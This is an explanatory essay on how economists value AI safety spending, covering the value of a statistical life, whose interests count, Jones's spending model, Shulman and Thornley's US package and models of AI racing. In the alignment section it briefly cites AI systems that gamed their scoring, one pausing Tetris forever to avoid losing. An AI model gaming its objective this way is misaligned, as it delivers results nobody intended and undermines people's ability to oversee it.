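# How to value AI safety spending when many of its beneficiaries cannot state their preferences

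## What does it mean to put a value on AI safety spending?

AI safety spending is the money, labour and computing power that people use to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. Capability spending uses the same resources to make AI systems more able. To judge whether a purchase of public safety is worth its price, economists usually use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money and measures each person's gain or loss by what that person would pay or accept. Governments have used this method for decades to assess policies on issues such as air pollution and drinking water. It is hard to apply to AI safety because many of those whom the spending might protect cannot say what the protection is worth to them. Some are small children, some do not exist yet, and some may not be people at all.

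### What the money buys

AI safety spending pays for research and for caution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want the US government to fund research on alignment (getting even very powerful AI systems to do what people intend), research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI) and work on the norms, policies and institutions that govern the technology. Alignment is hard because developers train a system by scoring its outputs, and a system can score well in ways that nobody wanted. One program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage, and when researchers moved the coin, it kept heading right. Caution means testing a system for longer before releasing it, and much of the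 burden is the resulting delay.

Spending on AI capabilities pays for bigger training runs and better algorithms, which make more able systems possible. What those systems produce could be worth a great deal. Stanford GSB (2024) quotes Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, as saying that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity", the imagined moment when technological growth becomes infinite. Jones cautions that his models are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

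The payoff of either kind of spending has to be estimated. Shulman and Thornley are concerned with AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. None has ever happened, so they have no past frequency to work from and rely on published judgments. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) at 10% over a century. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something close to it. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of the risk estimates they use, and they mention that in an earlier survey of such researchers, small changes in wording changed the answers by an implausible amount.

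Even if we knew the exact risk, we would still not know how far a given research programme lowers it. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for these unknowns. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending came to slightly more than 8% of GDP, but that it was zero in about a third of the scenarios, either because the risk was negligible or because the effort would have done no good. The value of capability spending is also uncertain, since the systems that might make everyone rich might also bring the catastrophe.

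Companies that build AI have to divide their money between safety and capabilities now, without waiting for better estimates, and competition pushes them toward capabilities. Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all are worse off when everyone does so. A laboratory expects its rivals to continue if it slows down alone, and if it also believes it is more careful than they are, it has a reason to keep competing. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

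### Gains, losses and compensation

Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The textbook case is pollution. The theory appendix to the US Environmental Protection Agency's economic guidelines (EPA, 2024) describes a firm whose pollution makes the households downwind ill. The firm does not bear that cost, so it typically ignores it and produces too much. A laboratory that risks other people's lives is in a similar position, and the market price of its product contains no information about what those people would pay to be safer.

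Cost-benefit analysis tries to supply the missing price. The analyst adds up what a policy is worth to everyone who gains and subtracts the losses to those it harms. But few policies benefit everybody, so the analyst needs a reason to let one person's gain make up for another's loss. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the modern answer to a short note that Nicholas Kaldor published in 1939. The note discussed Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high and landlords prosperous. Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins thought that economists had no justification for doing so. Kaldor replied that they did not need to, because a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers.

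The full version, the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test, adds a second condition that the losers must be unable to pay the winners enough to give up the change without ending up worse off than they would be under it. Suppose a rule that requires longer testing of new AI models is worth $50 million to the public and costs developers $30 million. The public could pay the developers $40 million, and both sides would be $10 million better off. The developers would pay at most $30 million to avoid the rule, which is less than the $50 million it is worth to the public, so the rule passes the test.

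The test does not require anyone to pay the $40 million. According to EPA, it concerns potential compensation and does not settle whether the outcome is fair, and government decides separately whether the winners should pay. The test also counts every dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it, which in practice favours people who have more money to offer. Another objection arises when the test is applied between generations, because people who do not exist yet can neither pay nor receive anything today.

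### Paying and accepting, asking and watching

There are two ways to measure a person's gain in money. In the benefits chapter of the same guidelines, EPA (2024) defines willingness to pay as the most that someone would voluntarily give for an improvement, and willingness to accept as the least that she would take to go without it. For a harm, willingness to accept is the least that she would take to put up with it. Willingness to pay starts from life without the improvement and willingness to accept starts from life with it, so choosing between them implies a view about whether she has a right to the improvement. For example, if a laboratory has a right to run a risky experiment, its neighbours have to pay it to stop, but if they have a right to be safe, the laboratory has to pay for their consent.

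Economists expect the two figures to be close when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the person can get something similar elsewhere. This may well be true for a slightly cleaner lake. It is much less likely to be true for a serious threat to someone's life, because she cannot pay more than she has but can refuse every offer.

Researchers can estimate either figure from stated preferences, which they infer from what people say or choose in a survey, or from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do. Shulman and Thornley give bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags as purchases that show what people pay for a little more safety, and US agencies rely mainly on studies of the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. But workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. Helmet buyers may also like how the helmet looks, and EPA notes that it is hard to separate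 out the part of the price that pays for the lower risk of death. Surveys avoid that problem, but respondents aren't spending real money. For some goods, though, researchers have little besides surveys. For example, surveys are the only method EPA lists for valuing a species that people want to exist but never use or visit.

All of this rests on a principle economists call consumer sovereignty, which says that the analysis should use the values of the people affected rather than the analyst's opinion of what is good for them. The rule is attractive for adults who manage their own money, but it gives much less guidance about babies, who can't state their preferences.

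### The value of a statistical life

Much of the benefit of AI safety, if there is one, consists of deaths that do not happen, and economists value those with a figure whose name misleads nearly everyone who meets it. Take 10,000 people, each of whom faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year from some hazard. On average the hazard will kill one of them. Suppose that each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and the payment would prevent one expected death. That total is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the size of the risk gives the same answer:

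$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

"Expected" here means an average. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance the hazard would have killed nobody that year, and about a 26% chance it would have killed two or more.

Other versions of the example differ only in their numbers. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, the same 10,000 people pay $900 each, for a VSL of $9 million. In EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people pay an average of $100 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, which again gives $10 million. Governments use similar figures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts the usual American value at around $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

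The VSL reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not the price of a named person's life. The $10 million came from 10,000 people who each offered $1,000 to remove a remote danger, without knowing whether it would ever have affected them. Their answers don't show what a family would pay to save a daughter who is certain to die otherwise. EPA tells its analysts not to write "value of life." The agency has also proposed expressing the same value in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death, which sounds less like the price of a person's life. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per person for each such chance.

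EPA's regulations typically change a person's chance of dying by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Economists' measurements of how people trade money against risks of that size are weak evidence of what people would pay to remove a much larger risk.

### Whose gains count

Before adding up gains and losses, the analyst has to decide whose to count. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, called this standing and complained that their colleagues had paid it too little attention. They said a person or other being can have standing by taking part in the decision, by having their preferences counted if they have meaningful ones, by having their welfare counted if they cannot express preferences, or by being represented by someone they did not choose. More than three decades later, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit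 Analysis*, still found that most government agencies offer only permissive or vague guidance. This vagueness matters because, as EPA warns, a benefit that nobody puts a number on effectively gets a weight of zero in the total.

AI safety has four groups of possible beneficiaries, and standing is a different problem for each.

**Living adults** are the least difficult case because researchers can survey them and watch what they buy. But their answers may not reflect an understanding of the risk, since even specialists disagree about its size. An AI catastrophe could also kill people everywhere, yet a national government may count only its own citizens, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation for the United States.

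**Young children, and people who will exist whatever anyone decides,** have or will have interests like anyone else's, but researchers cannot yet ask them about those interests. The University of Queensland textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* observes that an infant has no developed preferences and no money to back them. People born later will eventually have both. The analyst has to guess what they will want and then usually discounts the benefit, counting it for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, a benefit worth $1 million to someone a century from now counts as about $52,000 today.

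**People whose existence depends on the outcome** will never live if AI kills everyone first. Willingness to pay compares a person's life with and without an improvement, but these people would have no life without the improvement. This group may be larger than it looks. Crespi (2011), in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that the effects of any social policy spread until they change the genetic identity of everyone in later generations, and that cost-benefit analysis as currently practised ignores this. If he is right, the people who will exist whatever anyone decides include most of those born in the next few years but almost no one in the distant future. Changing which people live in 2200 is still different from determining whether anyone does. Many people doubt that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, so Shulman and Thornley base their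 argument on the present generation.

**Animals, and possibly AI systems,** are the group the standard method handles least directly. EPA values ecosystems by what they contribute to human well-being. Bees count because they pollinate crops, and a rare bird counts because people would pay to know that it survives, but an animal's own suffering counts only if someone would pay to prevent it. It is an open question whether AI systems have any welfare to count. If they do, safety spending might not benefit them at all. Some of it funds the ability to shut a system down or alter its goals, which could harm a system with interests of its own. An analyst who gave such a system standing might have to count it among those the spending harms.

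## How much would safety be worth to people alive today?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a quick estimate. If an American's VSL is $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to her. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so she would give up more than a year's income. Jones spreads the sum over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive and gets 5% to 10% of income a year. Before AI became the main worry, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used the value of lives to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction.

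But $100,000 is the price of eliminating the whole risk, which no one can offer. How much a country should spend depends on how much of the risk its money removes. Jones modeled this for AI, and Shulman and Thornley worked through a specific package of measures for the US government. Neither calculation needs to give any weight to future generations. Both value everyone alive at a figure that researchers derived from working adults, so a two-year-old's stake is counted as if she were an average adult.

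### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person living through one dangerous period that lasts T years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. During the period each of N people spends an amount x on safety, and the risk of extinction falls with spending like this:

d(x) = (1 − f)·d₀ + f·d₀·e^(−aNx)

Here d₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and f is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The rest, (1 − f)·d₀, remains however much people pay. The constant a sets how quickly spending reduces the risk, and e is about 2.718. The curve is steepest at the start, so the first dollars remove the most risk.

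The person has income y and consumes what is left, c = y − x. She gets satisfaction u(c) from consumption now and, if she survives, the value V of the rest of her life, which β discounts because it comes later. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − d(x))·β·V

Suppose she spends one more dollar on safety. She loses u′(c), the satisfaction that the last dollar of consumption gave her. She gains the fall in risk, −d′(x), times the value of the life at stake. If the gain is larger she should spend more, and if it is smaller she should spend less, so at the best level of spending the two are equal:

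u′(c) = −d′(x)·β·V

This is the first-order condition. To get a number out of it, Jones assumes that a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much, which makes u′(c) equal to 1/c². He also chooses units so that income and the population both equal 1. The mitigation share s, the fraction of income that goes to lowering the risk, is then the same as x, and the condition becomes:

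e^(aNs) = aN·f·d₀·v·(1 − s)²

Here v is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The other inputs are guesses or conventions, and the simulations described below draw each one uniformly from a range.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (d₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (f) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
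| Share of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove (r) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

A year's GDP is one-tenth of what the country earns in ten years, so it corresponds to x = 1/T. Spending that much leaves a fraction 1 − r of the removable risk, so aN = −T·ln(1 − r), or 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. For v, Jones values a 40-year-old's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000. When the danger arrives in ten years, she will have about 30 years left instead of 40, which reduces the 180 to 135, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it further to about 122.

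Multiplying 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 gives 4.2, so the equation to solve is:

e^(6.93s) = 4.2·(1 − s)²

With no spending the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.2, so the first dollar is well worth it. The two sides meet at about 3.0, when s is 15.8%. In the baseline, then, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade. Jones also changed the inputs one at a time:

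| Case | Best share of GDP | Extinction risk left | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Spending could remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Spending could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
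| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |

Halving the risk and halving the VSL both give 8.3% because the model multiplies the two together. The country should spend less than in the baseline if safety spending works badly, because it gets little for its money. It should also spend less if safety spending works very well, because a smaller amount removes most of the risk that spending can remove.

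Across Jones's 10 million simulations, the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs at zero fell to 12.8%.

The zeros come from a simple condition. If the right side of the equation is already below the left side before anyone has spent anything, even the first dollar is a waste. That happens when

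aN·f·d₀·v < 1

The baseline value is 4.2, so if only one factor in that product changed, it would have to fall to less than a quarter of its baseline for spending nothing to be the best choice. That would happen if the initial risk were below about 0.24%, or if money could remove less than about 12% of the risk.

The calculation has changed very little since March 2025. The abstract of the book-chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), gives the same headline figures. The only visible change of substance is that experts' warnings now concern "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson reports that in January 2026 Jones was still recommending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and more than 20% in some scenarios.

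### Checking the answer

The 8.1% is the average of the choices made in Jones's 10 million runs, in each of which the planner knows the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending. A real government has to choose one amount before it knows either, so its best choice may differ. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero, with everything else at the baseline. A planner who knew the risk would spend 15.8% in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 7.9%. A planner who didn't know would face an expected risk of 0.5%, for which the best choice is 8.3%. The difference is small here, but it need not always be small or go in the same direction.

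The model also has a much more serious problem with its units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, because the country pays every year for a decade, but measures the value of remaining life in single years of consumption. Ten years of costs therefore count as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.41 years of consumption, to each person. By the model's own valuation, the programme costs almost four times as much as it is worth.

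In the baseline from Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At a VSL of $10 million, that quarter-point reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person about $85,000, so nobody should accept the trade.

Counting all ten years of costs means dividing the right side of the equation by T. The baseline value of 4.2 drops to 0.42, so the first dollar of safety spending returns 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. Averaging over the ranges that Jones used in his main simulations gives a similar result, with the first dollar returning about 52 cents.

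The 15.8% could still hold if it were a one-time payment, measured as a share of a single year's GDP, and if safety spending were far more effective than the baseline assumes, with a year's GDP removing 99.9% of the removable risk instead of half. Spread over the decade, that payment would still be only about 1.6% of GDP a year.

Spending on AI safety isn't justified at a 1% risk and the baseline effectiveness, but it could be if the risk were larger or the research more effective. With the units corrected and the other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, a common median in surveys of AI researchers, the best share is 8.3% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1%, the best share is 1% of GDP a year if spending a full year's GDP would remove about 87% of the removable risk. That level of effectiveness may be plausible, since a year of American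 GDP is about $31 trillion, a lot of money for one research problem.

There is also a limit to how much is worth spending, however effective the research is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit applies to Jones's risk curve. In his baseline, the expected loss that money could prevent is 0.5% of 122 years of consumption, or 0.61 years, and 37% of that is 0.22 years. Over a decade, this is at most 2.2% of GDP a year. Spending more could be justified only if the risk were larger, more of it were removable, or lives were worth more than in this baseline.

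The size of the risk is disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than people and pursuing goals they did not intend) would harm people, without examining its incentives. If such a system often had reason to help people or leave them alone, the right value of d₀ would be lower. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides that respond to Jones's 2025 paper despite their date, Lashkari (2023) also raises doubts about the expert surveys, including whether the framing of the questions shaped the answers.

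Lashkari also asks whether a planner should work with a single probability. A planner who can't assign one might instead choose the policy with the best worst case. Whether this rule favors more spending depends on which cases she is willing to consider. She should spend heavily if the worst case is a large risk that research can reduce, and nothing if research can't reduce it.

### A package for the United States

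Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem with units by comparing a total cost with a total benefit. They consider ten years of US spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The Biden administration's biodefence plans, extended to a decade, would cost about $176 billion. A national system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would cost another $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and a little for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion to be cautious.

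They expect the package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, they put each American's chance of dying in one at 5/9 or more. The rest is multiplication:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
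2. For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives saved.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The deaths might come as late as the end of the decade, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package is therefore worth more than it costs. About 80% of the years of life it would save would go to Americans who are already alive, and 80% of $646 billion is $517 billion, which is still more than the $400 billion cost. So even someone who cares nothing about Americans born after 2025 should support it.

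Most of the assumptions tend to understate the benefits. The VSL is low, the discount rate is the highest that US regulators use, and the benefits exclude foreigners and any disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. With that cut, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The case is weaker if lives are valued the way health economists often value them. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit of the smaller cut is about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers still cite, the benefit would be less than the cost.

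The argument depends most on the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk. The VSL comes from decades of wage studies, and the cost comes mostly from published budgets. For the cut in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they have. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their test.

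The calculation supports AI spending less than it seems to, because AI accounts for about 3% of the listed costs and the calculation doesn't show how much of the 0.1 points it contributes. The pandemic measures make up most of the cost, and they can be justified without the argument about global catastrophe. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. A reader could therefore accept the package and still doubt the part about AI. But at the same values, $10 billion of AI safety spending would need to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself.

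### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The two calculations differ widely on how much $400 billion would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, that sum is a little over 1% of a year's GDP and would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much, and their preferred estimate is more than 100 times Jones's figure. Neither number comes from a measurement, but some of the gap may be real, since Shulman and Thornley's package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and their definition of a catastrophe is broader than extinction.

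Jones's slides from July 2025 end with a list of open questions, including what evidence there is that mitigation spending is effective. The slides also contain a rough calculation with placeholder inputs. If the risk is 0.1% and a 1% increase in spending cuts it by 0.1% of its current level, then it would be worth spending 1.8% of GDP. The March paper and the August slides use a response to spending that is ten times weaker and a risk that is ten times larger, and the result is still 1.8%. Lashkari's version of the same step has two question marks above the figure for effectiveness.

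A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand) also asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed each dollar buys, which a summary of his paper had left out. The commenter worried about what would happen if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem, because people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse. Jones's model doesn't allow for that possibility, since the worst outcome of spending in it is no reduction in risk.

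Two new papers treat the effectiveness of safety research as the main unknown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much this research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but not as a number that a regulator could use.

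Gan's model shows why the missing number, the productivity of safety research, matters. An AI laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a regulator wants to keep the hazard below roughly 1% a month. Without any safety research, the hazard from the most advanced AI model would be about 57 times that limit. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to believe, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety could halve the hazard every 2.9 months. It would then need at least 17 months to get below the limit. If the research is only 57% as productive, the laboratory would need about 30 months, even with all its computing power devoted to safety. In this scenario, that is the longest the regulator can allow before a rival might catch up.

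The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if a laboratory moved computing power from customers to safety research. Customers give up 11.5% of the AI services they would otherwise have received over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the laboratory uses most of that computing power early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. These gains are much larger than any in Jones's model, but they are no better founded. Gan describes the results as a scenario that rests on judgments about the risk, and the starting figure of 75% comes from the AI Futures Project.

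It is unclear what the money would pay for. Jones ends his August slides by calling $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify", and then asks which strategies would be effective. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, although governments have spent far less on defence against asteroids than a standard VSL would imply. Lashkari doubts that one can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most of the measures experts propose would affect both. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence at the moment is to slow down AI dramatically, and that people are not doing so because AI is too valuable to them. If he is right, most of the cost of safety is the AI progress people would give up, which a research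 budget does not include.

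## How should a dollar for safety be weighed against a dollar for capability?

If most of the cost of safety is lost AI progress, nobody can judge a safety budget without asking what that progress is worth. The economists' rule for dividing money between two uses is to keep moving it toward the better one until the last dollar does equal good in each. For safety and capability spending, that point comes when

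r·V = G − q·V

Here V is the loss from a catastrophe in dollars, counting everyone it would harm, and r is how much the last dollar spent on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe. G is what the last dollar spent on capability is worth to the developer and its users, and q is how much that dollar raises the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion to spend. Safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is worth $3.3 billion to 330 million Americans at a VSL of $10 million. Capability research would earn the laboratory $2 billion and give users another $1 billion of value that they don't pay for. It would also raise the chance of extinction by one in ten million, which costs Americans $330 million. The country gains about $2.7 billion from the capability research and $3.3 billion from the safety research, so the money should go to safety.

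The laboratory's owners value the research differently. If their company is worth $1 trillion and extinction would destroy it, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs them an expected $1 million. To them, the safety research is worth $1 million and the capability research is worth $2 billion. They can charge customers for some kinds of safety, such as a chatbot that doesn't leak private data. But they can't easily charge for protection from extinction, because people who refuse to pay are protected too.

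The owners also ignore the $1 billion that users gain for free. If safety research did nothing and AI were harmless, a laboratory might well spend too little on capability.

### What rivals do to the choice

Competition can make the problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms building it, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the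 firm may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the chance of doom if there are few firms but raises it if there are many, which complicates the case for simply giving laboratories more money.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even a much larger catastrophe would not give a firm more reason to wait if the harm fell equally on both rivals, whoever caused it. The harm would reduce the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it would cancel out when the firm compared them.

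But the cancellation holds only if a firm's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speeds in response to each other, and find that profit-seeking firms can sometimes pause together without a government forcing them to. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results as showing that a permanent race is possible when risk is low but not when it is high, which is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion. Such a pause is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. Competition can also make firms move too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

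### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what a planner who cares about everyone, rather than a laboratory, should do. The figures here come from the working-paper version (Jones, 2023).

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner should continue using the AI. But as people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

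How long the planner should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner should then run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a total risk of one in three. If γ is 2, as in Jones's spending model, extra consumption loses value faster, and the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should never start in either case.

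Jones's second model has a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies at once. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI when nothing goes wrong, the largest risk worth taking is

1 − U₀/U₁

Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and an AI that cuts the death rate in half.

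| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figures for infinite consumption are low because satisfaction has an upper limit in Jones's model when γ is 2. A person's satisfaction is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average is 1. Someone with average consumption has 6 units of satisfaction today and could never have more than 7, however rich she became, but she would lose all 6 if she died. Ordinary growth would eventually bring her close to 7 anyway, so the singularity would mostly get her there sooner.

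In Jones's August 2025 slides, the cutoff is "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, somewhat stricter than the 4.9% in the working paper. Like much of the economics literature, he prefers values of γ above 1. At 1 or below, his planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity, an implication he finds unappealing.

Poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption does more for them. By the same formula, with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept about a 10% risk for 10% growth, twice the cutoff for an average American. Most of the world's people consume even less, so a cutoff based on the average American may be too strict for them, though the same decision affects everyone.

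### Does delay cost lives?

Lower mortality changes the answer much more than growth does. Someone who faces a 1% chance of death each year and discounts the future at 1% has 50 discounted years of life ahead of her (1 ÷ 0.02). If AI halves her annual risk of death, she has about 67 (1 ÷ 0.015). A 25% chance of dying immediately would bring the 67 back down to 50. If death from AI is no worse to her than death from cancer, she should accept a risk of up to about 25% for the longer life alone. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26% when γ is 2, which is most of the 29% in the table.

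The main argument against delaying advanced AI is that people are dying now of diseases it might cure, and each year of waiting means more of these deaths. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about AI, examines this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

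But the cutoffs in Jones's table compare AI now with no AI ever, while the usual alternative is AI later, after more safety work. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait as long as the risk can be reduced. His numbers give a rough estimate of how much the risk must fall to justify waiting. Suppose an AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, but has a 10% risk of causing extinction if people use it today. With γ at 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%. For an AI with a 2% risk and no effect on mortality, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about 0.16 percentage points.

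So Bostrom's patient should have the operation today only if the surgeon isn't improving fast enough. Waiting is worth the lives lost in the meantime if it removes half a percentage point of risk a year, but not if nobody learns anything. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (effective altruists), a forum post on Jones's paper, adds pauses to his model. Its author later found an error in the code behind the original results, and some pauses are worthwhile in the corrected results.

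The medical benefits may also be available without the most dangerous systems. Jones lists focusing on narrow AI, for example in medical research, as one possible way to reduce the risk. If specialised systems could cure cancer, fewer people would die because of a delay in building superintelligence.

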